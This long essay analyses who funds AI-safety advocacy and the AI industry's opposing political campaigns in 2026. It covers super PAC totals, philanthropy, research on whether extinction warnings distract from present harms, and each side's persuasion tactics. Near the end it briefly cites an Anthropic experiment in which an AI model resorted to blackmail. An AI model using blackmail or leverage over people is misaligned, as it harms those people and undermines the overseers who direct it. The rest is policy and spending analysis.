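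Arguing that one side is right also fails to show that the two sides differ, because an AI company can defend its paid claims in the same way. Anyone who makes this argument must first settle the dispute that the campaigns are about.

### Causes that nobody can sell

When Smith asked Berger whether he minded that traditional philanthropists find some of his causes weird, such as shrimp welfare, Berger answered that philanthropy has a different role from markets and democracy. He said it suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but might not win "50-plus percent" of a vote and have no "clear market constituency". He added that AI safety had seemed just as strange ten years earlier, and that his organisation took it up because a small chance of an enormous outcome justified the attention.

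This accounts for much of the pattern that Nirit Weiss-Blatt documented. A company can pay for advertising out of the sales it brings in, but nobody earns revenue by preventing a catastrophe. The benefit goes to everyone, including those who paid nothing, so most people have little reason to pay. Governments could step in, but Berger says that they move more slowly than philanthropists and that the official AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Under these conditions, a few rich and unusually worried people will provide most of the money whether or not they are right to worry, so the concentration of donors is poor evidence of a plot.

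It also gives the critics an argument. If a cause lacks majority support and its donors pay for persuasion until it has a majority, they appear to have bought that majority. Berger has claimed a related kind of influence for Open Philanthropy, which gave more than $580 million to build the field of AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes him writing in 2024 that without the funder's grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act". Critics may fairly ask why people who call their causes non-majoritarian should shape the majority that the public buy-in test relies on.

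But Berger was talking about philanthropy in general, and much of what he funds does not need majority support. A vaccine works whatever voters think of it, and Redwood can study AI systems without persuading anyone outside the field. The critics' argument applies to the money that pays for public persuasion. Even there, every new cause begins with a minority. Parents who want a crossing outside a school may start with 12 signatures and reach 1,000 after a rich neighbour pays for leaflets, but the neighbour's money alone does not make that support manufactured.

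Berger's explanation may also be going out of date. After Coxon's resignation, thezvi cited a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. A cause that popular might be able to fund itself through small donations, but people can agree with a cause without caring enough to donate to it. When the pollster David Shor ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters, AI came 22nd, even after a sharp rise.

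## The case that both campaigns speak for technology money

Some critics accept the symmetry objection and use it to criticise both sides. They say that technology fortunes fund both AI-risk advocacy and industry campaigns, and that neither represents people who worry mainly about work, surveillance, discrimination, children or nearby data centres. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues that talk of extinction has benefited AI companies. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says the money on both sides has polarised policy. The blogger Nick Heer sees the 2026 contest as a proxy war between companies.

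The same industry pays for both the technology and much of the work on its risks. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes the research on existential risk that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund, and a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $14 million of his own money to the study, which tests one possible answer to job losses from AI.

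### Extinction as a safer subject

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, a newsletter article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI executives with the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by talking about future catastrophes, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. On this account, fear is useful because it delays regulation, whether or not it also sells shares.

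His evidence is a sequence of events. In 2021 the European Commission's documents did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning from the Center for AI Safety's letter and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

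This sequence fits Kayser-Bril's theory but does not establish it, because ordinary lobbying against expensive rules could also explain von der Leyen's change of course. He treats both letters as the work of executives, but non-profits organised them. The Future of Life Institute published the call for a moratorium, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives ever agreed on a plan and thinks it more likely that they noticed how well the story worked.

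In AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp explain why the story about superintelligence would suit a company. If superintelligence stays under control, profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. A company can therefore fund research on extinction without threatening its current business, whereas a rule against discriminatory software would cost it money now.

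Müller and Spielkamp also object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and no harm to people alive today can outweigh the result. But the 1% is experts' personal judgement, since nobody can observe repeated trials as they can with a coin. Müller and Spielkamp add that human rights violations might also lead to collapse, by eroding democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. They think longtermists neglect this possibility because it is harder to model.

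The business argument works best against warnings that come with no binding rules, such as von der Leyen's, and badly against calls to ban superintelligence. The objection to longtermism also doesn't apply to many of the people who are worried. Anyone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of the danger over the next decade has reason enough to worry without considering future generations.

### Polarised policy and a proxy war

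Hickok objects to what the money has done to politics. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety as something either to "lean into" or to push back against, as the Trump administration does. She thinks this undermines policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

By July 2025, a month before Leading the Future began, both the researchers worried about existential risk and the ethics groups rooted in civil rights and privacy had lost influence in Washington, as Fortune (2025) described. The timing suggests that money was at most part of the cause. Philanthropic funding was already years old and may have contributed. But if the two camps had simply been competing for the same attention, one should have gained what the other lost, and instead an administration that cared most about speed and rivalry with China sidelined both.

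Heer criticizes the election-year campaigns in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. A marketing agency offered influencers money to spread Build American AI's warnings about China, and Heer says these influencers are helping to settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic, a donor to Public First, gets to write AI policy. He adds, "Apparently, “neither” is not an option." He notes that both camps treat Chinese AI as a threat, while people outside the United States and China may feel threatened by both countries.

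People with very different politics share his suspicion, but distrust of both companies does not lead them to the same policies. Joe Grogan, a former domestic policy adviser to Trump, calls OpenAI and Anthropic "firms pursuing their own advantage" in *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection*. He wants more competition and faster building. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants workers to organise against the industry's power.

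The proxy-war reading fits the super PACs better than it fits AI-risk advocacy as a whole, since the Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit what OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to build. It doesn't fully fit the super PACs either, because Leading the Future's backers include the AI search company Perplexity, which has no obvious reason to want OpenAI to write the rules. A broader version of Heer's claim is easier to defend. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes technology moguls sending Washington rival blueprints for superintelligence and disagreeing over whether to spread powerful AI or contain it. That debate leaves little room for people who do not want superintelligence built.

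Public First Action answers that the public agrees with it. SpaceWar reports that the group counts public opinion as an advantage over its richer rival, and that polls show broad support for AI safety measures. But a group can agree with people without representing them, just as a landlord can support the same rent law as his tenants and still be the wrong person to negotiate it for them.

Voters can choose neither side. Micah Lasher won the New York primary that Alex Bores lost, although no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. He told both camps he would not take his cues from them, according to Everything-PR, a public relations site that relays Fortune's reporting.

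### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

This position depends largely on the claim that attention to extinction draws attention away from present harms. Nature made this claim in a 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. The UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts.

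Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on ordinary people. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

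The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the rise in the third was too small to be reliable once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third experiment, which compared the two kinds of harm most fully, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

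One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after the correction. The drop did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, all American. Hoes and Gilardi therefore describe the effects on present harms as mixed and conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes told the University of Zurich more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

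This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about how newspapers and legislatures divide their attention. A participant can rate one danger higher without rating another lower, but an editor has only one front page, and a committee with four days for hearings has to choose its witnesses. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines rather than years of coverage, and the participants were volunteers on a survey website, not ministers or editors.

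*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. Kayser-Bril's claim about von der Leyen concerns these wider effects, so the experiments do not test it. To test it, researchers would have to compare news coverage, hearings and draft laws from before and after the warnings became prominent. Grant totals are not enough. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research, but research on discrimination would not necessarily have received that money otherwise.

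### Unions, churches and other foundations

Other groups have begun to speak for themselves, sometimes together with safety campaigners, which is the best reply to the claim that nobody speaks for everyone else. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel, many without knowing who else was coming, and the organisers deliberately kept industry out, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays a report by The Verge. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Hickok's own organisation.

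The declaration contains 33 principles. Several protect children, others cover privacy and monopolies, and one requires democratic support for decisions about AI's role in transforming work. The declaration also repeats the public buy-in test almost word for word. But none of the principles mentions discrimination, electricity, water or data centres. People who worry about a biased benefits system or a noisy server farm can fairly say that even this broad coalition left out their concerns.

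The coalition is not independent of technology money either. The Future of Life Institute helped to organise the meeting and published the result. Its announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), also promoted the Institute's own advertising campaign of up to $8 million. The unions, however, do not need the Institute to tell them what their own members want. *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Randi Weingarten, president of the teachers' federation, called for a human being to be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot", and that the head of the Teamsters wanted safety drivers in robotaxis.

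Safety campaigners may be the weaker partner in the coalition against AI. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls them a "very junior partner" because labour and environmental groups have larger constituencies and bigger lobbies. When Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt data-centre construction, Sanders spoke at length about existential risk, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, immigration enforcement and electricity costs. This makes it hard to argue that safety donors control the whole opposition. It is also a problem for Heer's critics, because an alliance this uneven could break up as soon as its members have to choose between their demands.

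Foundations outside the AI industry also pay for work on AI. The largest such effort considered here is Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation and nine other funders announced in October 2025. They pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, work and security. Two of the funders have roots in technology. Omidyar Network, which co-chairs the initiative (Omidyar Network, 2025), grew out of the fortune of eBay's founder, and the Packard Foundation grew out of Hewlett-Packard. But those fortunes do not depend on whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets what it wants.

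The pledge averages $100 million a year, and much of it will pay for research and community projects, not persuasion. The charitable foundation that holds 26% of OpenAI planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026 alone, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The two now fund similar kinds of organisation. In September Humanity AI (2026) offered $10 million for community-led projects, including efforts to "challenge AI that doesn't serve communities". Three weeks later OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 non-profits to explore how AI could help the people they serve. The OpenAI grants are unrestricted, and recipients may choose not to use AI at all. Still, a local charity that depends on this money may hesitate to campaign against OpenAI. Some groups see the danger. Transformer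 reports that several child-safety organisations left a coalition once they realised that OpenAI was paying for it.

### A seat for people whom neither campaign represents

Holders of this position object partly to the question used in the public buy-in test. A warehouse worker may care less about whether anyone builds superintelligence than about the software that times her breaks. She can answer a poll about superintelligence, but nobody can learn from her answer what she wants at work. Müller and Spielkamp make a related complaint, that treating superintelligence as inevitable shifts the question from which AI systems people want to how to control one that is coming anyway. They want the communities that AI affects to take part in governing it.

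That demand is compatible with a ban on superintelligence. Unions, parents' groups and towns with data centres could help decide when the public had really agreed to lift the ban, so that the decision did not rest on which campaign had the better advertising. The demand is also compatible with having no ban, because the same people need a say over the systems already in use. Proving that technology money pays for both campaigns therefore does not settle whether to prohibit superintelligence, but it does give a reason to look for the public's consent outside the two campaigns' claims about it.

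The public need not be American, either. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither visions of utopia or catastrophe nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do to the global South. It cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that predates today's language models. If superintelligence could endanger everyone, a test based only on Americans' views would leave out most of the people at risk, however fairly both American campaigns behaved.

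## How much each side has spent

Technology money pays for much of both campaigns, but the two sides spend it differently. In the 2026 congressional elections, the main network favoring light AI regulation spent about a third more on candidates than its rival, which favors stronger rules. Some people cite much larger totals, including a claim that AI safety donors run a $43 billion machine. Donors have promised but not given most of that sum, and much of the rest went to health, research and party politics.

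The comparison also depends on whether Anthropic's $40 million in gifts to Public First Action counts as spending by safety campaigners or by industry. Moving it from the campaigners' total to industry's can turn near-equality into an industry advantage of more than four to one.

### The 2026 midterms

Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to Bloomberg's post-election report, carried by NDTV Profit. These figures would mean that supporters of regulation outspent the industry. But Public First supplied its own figure, and Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, which record spending on federal candidates, account for less than half of it.

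PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026) adds up those filings to 11 November. By its count, Public First's super PACs spent $26.8 million for and against candidates, while Leading the Future's spent $36.0 million. The count rightly leaves out $47.0 million that groups on Leading the Future's side gave to other committees. Leading the Future's main super PAC reports no candidate advertising of its own. It passes money to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm, which buy the advertising. Adding the transfers to the advertising would count the same money twice, as Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) warns.

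The Intercept's separate analysis of the filings gives almost the same result. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, adds general-election spending up to 26 October of $7.4 million by Leading the Future and $1.1 million by Public First. The total is $59.2 million, compared with the $62.8 million that PaidForPolitics counts for both networks about two weeks later. Spending in the last days of the campaign could easily explain the difference.

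The filings therefore agree with one another, but it is unclear why both networks' headline figures are so much higher. Public First's figure is at least $36 million above the filings. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) and can spend on issues without reporting it to the FEC. Anthropic's $40 million in gifts and the $26.8 million in filings add up to $66.8 million, close to what Public First claims. But Anthropic barred the use of its gifts to influence elections, and Bloomberg describes the $63 million as money spent to promote candidates. If the claim includes Anthropic's gifts, it is a poor measure of election spending.

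An earlier, lower estimate is another reason for caution about Public First's $63 million figure. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi 2026) reported in mid-October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million during the election cycle. That total covered Public First as well as donations from individual researchers and Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers that had raised $11.7 million. Public First alone could hardly have reached $63 million three weeks later unless its figure covers activities that the earlier one left out.

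For Leading the Future, the gap between Bloomberg's figure and the filings is about $18 million, and some of it can be traced:

- The network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winner of the race for governor of Florida. FEC filings do not cover state races.
- Two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. PaidForPolitics shows only $2.3 million, all from American Mission. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* names the other committee as Building the Future.
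- The main super PAC had paid out $52.16 million by 14 October. After subtracting its transfers to other committees, about $5 million remains for its own costs.

Together these items come to roughly $10 million. Bloomberg does not explain the rest, which may include issue advertising or further state races.

The network looks larger still when measured by money raised or pledged. In February 2026 it planned to spend up to $125 million on candidates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bloomberg calls the same $140 million "committed", a weaker claim than "raised". The main super PAC's filings show that it had received $75.98 million by 14 October.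 Affiliates that don't have to publish their accounts may hold part of the difference, but some promised money never came, because Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

Broader counts include other committees. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the technology writer Molly White runs, counted $79 million in spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. In August, its count was $55.5 million spent out of $107 million raised, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The final figure is less than half of the $166 million that the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent in the same elections.

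Much of this money did not pay for messages about AI. Leading the Future decided early on to advertise on subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration. The other side did much the same. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes an advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, that quoted President Trump's praise of her. Such advertising can elect an ally to Congress, or make lawmakers afraid to oppose the group behind it, without influencing what voters think about AI. Election totals are therefore a poor guide to how much either side has spent on changing the public's mind about superintelligence.

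### The race for New York's 12th District

The most expensive contest between the networks was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Public First supported Alex Bores in the race, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law.

PaidForPolitics counts $15.0 million spent for Bores and $8.2 million against him. (The Intercept's combined figure is $21.3 million, about $2 million lower.) Supporters of regulation thus spent nearly twice as much as their opponents on the biggest contest, so Public First has not been on the less-funded side in every race. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

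The race also distorts the national totals, because it accounted for 56% of what Public First's super PACs spent on federal candidates but only 23% of what Leading the Future spent. Without it, the totals fall to $11.8 million for Public First and $27.8 million for Leading the Future. In the rest of the country, the industry outspent Public First by more than two to one, compared with 1.3 to one overall.

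Each network's money also helped the other raise funds. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and belongs to New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared politicians would stay silent if a rich and "ruthless" group might attack them. Bloomberg reports that the network's part in defeating Bores mobilised AI safety advocates. It also started the employee protests that led Brockman to withdraw his second gift. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

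### Where Anthropic's money belongs

The table compares the money each side received, not the money it spent, under each way of classifying Anthropic's $40 million. Leading the Future's main super PAC received $76.0 million by 14 October. Public First's super PACs must have received at least the $26.8 million they spent. Under Anthropic's terms, that sum includes none of its own gifts.

| Treatment of Anthropic's $40 million | Safety side | Industry side | Industry's advantage |
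|---|---|---|---|
| Safety money | $66.8 million | $76.0 million | 1.1 to 1 |
| Industry money | $26.8 million | $116.0 million | 4.3 to 1 |
| Neither | $26.8 million | $76.0 million | 2.8 to 1 |

These amounts are minimums, because some groups on both sides don't have to publish their accounts. The table also moves only the company's own gifts. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave Public First's super PAC more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. At least $5.5 million more had come through Public First Action from donors it does not name by the time Transformer published *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Some of those donors may work at Anthropic.

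Several observers treat Anthropic as part of the industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups the company with OpenAI, Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and finds that AI companies and individuals like these have given more than $180 million to political groups. Molly White says in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the election contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". On this view, an AI company that asks for regulation is still part of the industry, especially if the rules might hurt its competitors more.

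One argument for counting Anthropic's spending as safety money is that a voter who sees an advertisement for stricter rules receives the same message whether Anthropic or an individual donor paid for it. Another is that a company may support rules that will cost it money.

Anthropic's gifts to Public First arguably belong to neither side, at least when the argument is about superintelligence. Public First wants safeguards, not a ban, and Anthropic is trying to build more powerful AI. The gifts do not pay anyone to tell the public to reject superintelligence, so they should not count as money spent manufacturing opposition to it. They also do not help Leading the Future resist regulation.

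Anthropic's gifts belong with the campaign for regulation if the aim is to measure which messages had money behind them, and with the industry if the aim is to measure how independent that campaign is of AI companies. It is unfair to switch between these rules within one argument. Public First would be doing so if it counted Anthropic's money as evidence of its own strength and then presented the contest as one between citizens and technology companies. Critics would be making the same mistake if they counted Anthropic's founders as AI safety donors but left the company out when adding up the industry's wealth.

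### An earlier quarrel over climate money

A dispute about climate campaigning depended on the same kind of decision. In 2011 the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet published *Climate Shift*, a report on the failed attempt to pass a US law capping carbon emissions. He found that environmental groups and their allies had resources close to those of their opponents, although many environmentalists believed they had lost to a far richer side.

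Robert Brulle, a sociologist who studies the environmental movement, and other critics disputed how the spending was counted. The environmental groups' allies included large companies that supported a cap on emissions but also lobbied on taxes, trade and government contracts. One problem was that counting these companies' whole lobbying budgets as support for the climate bill made the environmental side look richer than it was.

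The comparison with Anthropic is useful but imperfect. Its $40 million went to a single group that works on AI policy, so there is no need to subtract spending on unrelated subjects, but there is doubt about whose interests the money serves. The climate precedent is closer for lobbying by companies such as Google or Amazon, which want many things from Congress besides favourable AI laws.

### Taking the $43 billion apart

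The largest figure for AI-risk advocacy comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group that wants federal law to override state regulation of AI. The group says that a small network of effective altruist donors and people linked to Anthropic has "deployed" $5.9 billion and promised another $37.8 billion. The table subtracts, one category at a time, the money not meant for persuading the public about AI.

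| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | | $43.7 billion |
| Pledges | $37.8 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Giving to parties and candidates | $0.6 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Coefficient Giving's grants outside AI safety | About $3.3 billion | About $2.0 billion |
| Technical research | | |

The pledges are the easiest part of the total to remove. The amount matches Transformer's early estimate of the Anthropic founders' non-binding promises, and the founders could spend all of the money on malaria rather than AI safety. Valuing the same pledges at the listing price would raise the total to almost $118 billion without anybody giving another dollar.

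The next step is to subtract $611 million in political giving, assuming the $5.9 billion includes it. The Bull Moose Project says 99.8% of this money went to Democrats. The donors include LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. People give to a political party for many reasons, so a donation to the Democrats is not evidence that the donor was funding AI-risk advocacy.

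Coefficient Giving's work in other fields is the largest item after the pledges. The Bull Moose Project counts $3.9 billion of the funder's grants, and Smith puts its total giving to date at $7 billion. But Coefficient is a major funder of global health and farm animal welfare, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy put its giving to build the field of AI safety at more than $580 million. Replacing the $3.9 billion with that figure removes about $3.3 billion. This is approximate because Coefficient's AI giving has continued to grow.

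The remaining $2.0 billion is roughly comparable to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's count of $1.6 billion for organisations concerned with existential risk, but it still includes a great deal of research. Campos and Schiff observe in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that this branch of philanthropy is unusually focused on technical problems rather than social ones. A $36 million grant to Redwood Research and a $30 million grant to OpenAI fit that description. This section subtracts nothing further because no published breakdown separates all of the research from the advocacy.

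Adding up known payments for persuasion is more informative. The Future of Life Institute set aside up to $8 million for its advertising campaign. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site about who makes people anxious about AI, reports that $1.2 million of this went to North Carolina. Public First's super PACs spent $26.8 million, some of it on advertisements that never mentioned AI. Anthropic's gifts bring the sum to about $75 million, or less than 0.2% of the claimed total.

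The true amount is certainly higher, since this sum omits payments to YouTube presenters and campaign staff salaries, among other things. Even four times this sum would be less than 1% of $43.7 billion.

This subtraction is strict, and the Bull Moose Project could fairly object to parts of it. Its complaint includes fellowships that place staff in Senate offices and government departments, which can affect policy without persuading voters. Research also gives campaigners material. Anthropic's blackmail experiment was technical work before it appeared in *The AI Doc*. These are good reasons to care about the $2.0 billion, but not to treat it as an advertising budget.

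### An equally inflated industry total

A critic of the industry could use the same method to produce a total far larger than the Bull Moose Project's, by counting the hundreds of billions of dollars that AI companies are investing in data centres and other infrastructure. But building a data centre isn't persuasion, even if the company also sends leaflets to the neighbours to win permission for it, so only the money spent on the leaflets should count.

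Product advertising should be counted separately from spending on political persuasion. An advertisement that shows a chatbot helping a child with fractions exists to sell subscriptions, so it should not count as a campaign against regulation. But it may also make AI seem friendly and normal to millions of people. It also pays for itself through sales, and AI safety groups have nothing similar.

Donations meant to help a party should be excluded from the industry's total, as they were from the safety side's. Elon Musk gave $486 million to support Republicans in the midterms, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). His company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, but he was mainly trying to elect Republicans. Anyone who counts his money as AI industry spending would also have to add the Democratic donations back to the safety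 side's total.

The comparison should also exclude unspent money. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) counted more than $237 million raised by 17 committees in June, but just over $54 million spent. Innovation Council Action's $100 million should be excluded because Transformer had found no record of political spending by the group as of June. Meta's $65 million for two super PACs working on state elections has only been announced. The Campaign Legal Center's figure of $180 million counts gifts, not spending, and would fall to about $140 million without Anthropic's.

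After these subtractions, the traceable spending is about $41 million: $36.0 million on federal candidates, roughly $2.5 million more for Graham, over $2 million in Florida and about half a million by Build American AI on Google and Meta advertisements. Build American AI also offered creators $5,000 a video, according to Huxiu, but it does not have to disclose how many videos it bought. Both campaigns' known spending on persuasion is therefore in the tens of millions, whereas the inflated totals are in the tens or hundreds of billions.

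### What share sales could add

The present totals could soon be small compared with new philanthropic giving. Before Anthropic's listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would together create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger told Smith that if the new donors spent 10% of this a year, as Ransohoff assumed, they would give away about $40 billion annually, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations.

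Most of this money would probably not go to AI campaigns. But 1% of $40 billion is $400 million, about five times what all AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections. US charities cannot legally campaign for candidates, so gifts made through them would go to research, fellowships and issue advertising. Donors who want to influence elections can sell shares and give the proceeds directly.

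It is unclear which side would gain from the new wealth. Smith expects it to be distributed mainly through Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation. Both fund work on making society more resilient to AI, but their donors' wealth would still depend on the companies.

### The ledger by channel

In this table, "safety" includes groups that want regulation as well as those that want a ban. An empty cell does not mean zero. Anthropic's gifts have their own row so readers can decide where to count them.

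| Channel | Side | Amount | What the figure counts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal elections | Safety | $26.8 million | Spent for or against candidates | PaidForPolitics, to 11 November 2026 |
| Federal elections | Industry | $36.0 million | Spent for or against candidates | PaidForPolitics, to 11 November 2026 |
| State elections | Safety | | | |
| State elections | Industry | Over $2 million | Spent on the race for governor of Florida | NDTV Profit, November 2026 |
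| Issue advertising | Safety | Up to $8 million | Future of Life Institute's budget | Huxiu, for February 2026 |
| Issue advertising | Industry | $0.5 to $0.6 million | Build American AI's spending on Google and Meta | Transformer, to early March 2026 |
| Issue advocacy | Anthropic | $40 million | Given to Public First Action | Libnanews, for February and July 2026 |
| Lobbying | Safety | | | |
| Lobbying | Industry | | | |
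| Grants to advocacy groups | Safety | Over $2.5 million | Recommended for Encode and the AI Futures Project | Amuse on X, for 2025 |
| Grants to advocacy groups | Industry | | | |
| Safety research | Safety | $36 million | One grant to Redwood Research | Smith, for November 2025 |
| Safety research | Industry | | | |
| Product advertising | Industry | | | |

**Elections.** The industry side spent more on federal candidates, and its lead was much larger outside New York. It probably also led in state elections if Meta spent even a modest part of what it announced, but the announcements alone are not proof.

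Issue advertising is the channel most relevant to the symmetry objection, because its messages are actually about AI, but its spending is also the least well documented. The Future of Life Institute's budget is larger than Build American AI's traceable spending. However, that budget is only an upper limit on what the institute could have spent on ads, and the Build American AI figure covers only two advertising platforms over a few months. This evidence doesn't show which side spent less.

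US law requires organisations to report what they spend on lobbying and which issues they raise, but not how much they spend on each issue. A total for Google would mix AI with competition law and taxes. The largest technology companies very probably outspend AI safety groups here, but a precise ratio would repeat the mistake that critics found in the climate figures.

Philanthropists have given far more for work on AI risk than the few grants in the ledger. But most of that money is not spent on reaching the public, so it cannot be compared dollar for dollar with an industry advertising budget.

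Of the two sides, only the companies advertise products. Even a small effect of this advertising on public attitudes could matter, because it reaches people who never see a political message about AI. The companies would pay for it even if no one proposed to regulate them.

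## Which tactics each side has used

Both sides pay online creators to spread their message, both have published misleading material, and both take money from donors whose names are not public. They differ most in their use of false identities. A contractor for Leading the Future used a news site that sent questions under an invented reporter's name, and nobody has shown that a safety group did the same. The nearest equivalent on the safety side is Humans First, a conservative protest group that Center for AI Safety staff reportedly founded.

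Spending totals cannot show whether a campaign deceived anyone. It is more useful to ask both sides the same five questions:

1. Does the audience learn who the sponsor is?
2. Who controls the script?
3. Are the speakers who they claim to be?
4. Are the claims accurate?
5. Can the public find out who the donors are?

### Creators whom safety groups pay

ControlAI pays YouTube creators because few people watch its own channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the channel's videos together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, that drew 1.8 million views.

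The money buys an audience that already trusts the presenter, so viewers need to know about the payment. Someone who hears a favourite science presenter discuss the dangers of AI may assume he chose the subject himself. ControlAI speaks openly about these deals, but The Inquirer does not report whether the videos disclosed them.

It is also unclear who controlled the scripts. Green said he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with both critics of AI hype and people who fear extinction. He leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", so ControlAI evidently does not insist on presenters who share its fears. But a sceptical presenter might write his own script or read out a sponsor's, and there is no way to tell which happened without knowing the terms of the deal.

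The Future of Life Institute also funds creators, and has supported 30 projects since it opened a digital media accelerator in 2025. Its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. Some of the creators who work with safety groups post mostly about other subjects, and some of the videos explain how fast AI is improving without discussing catastrophe.

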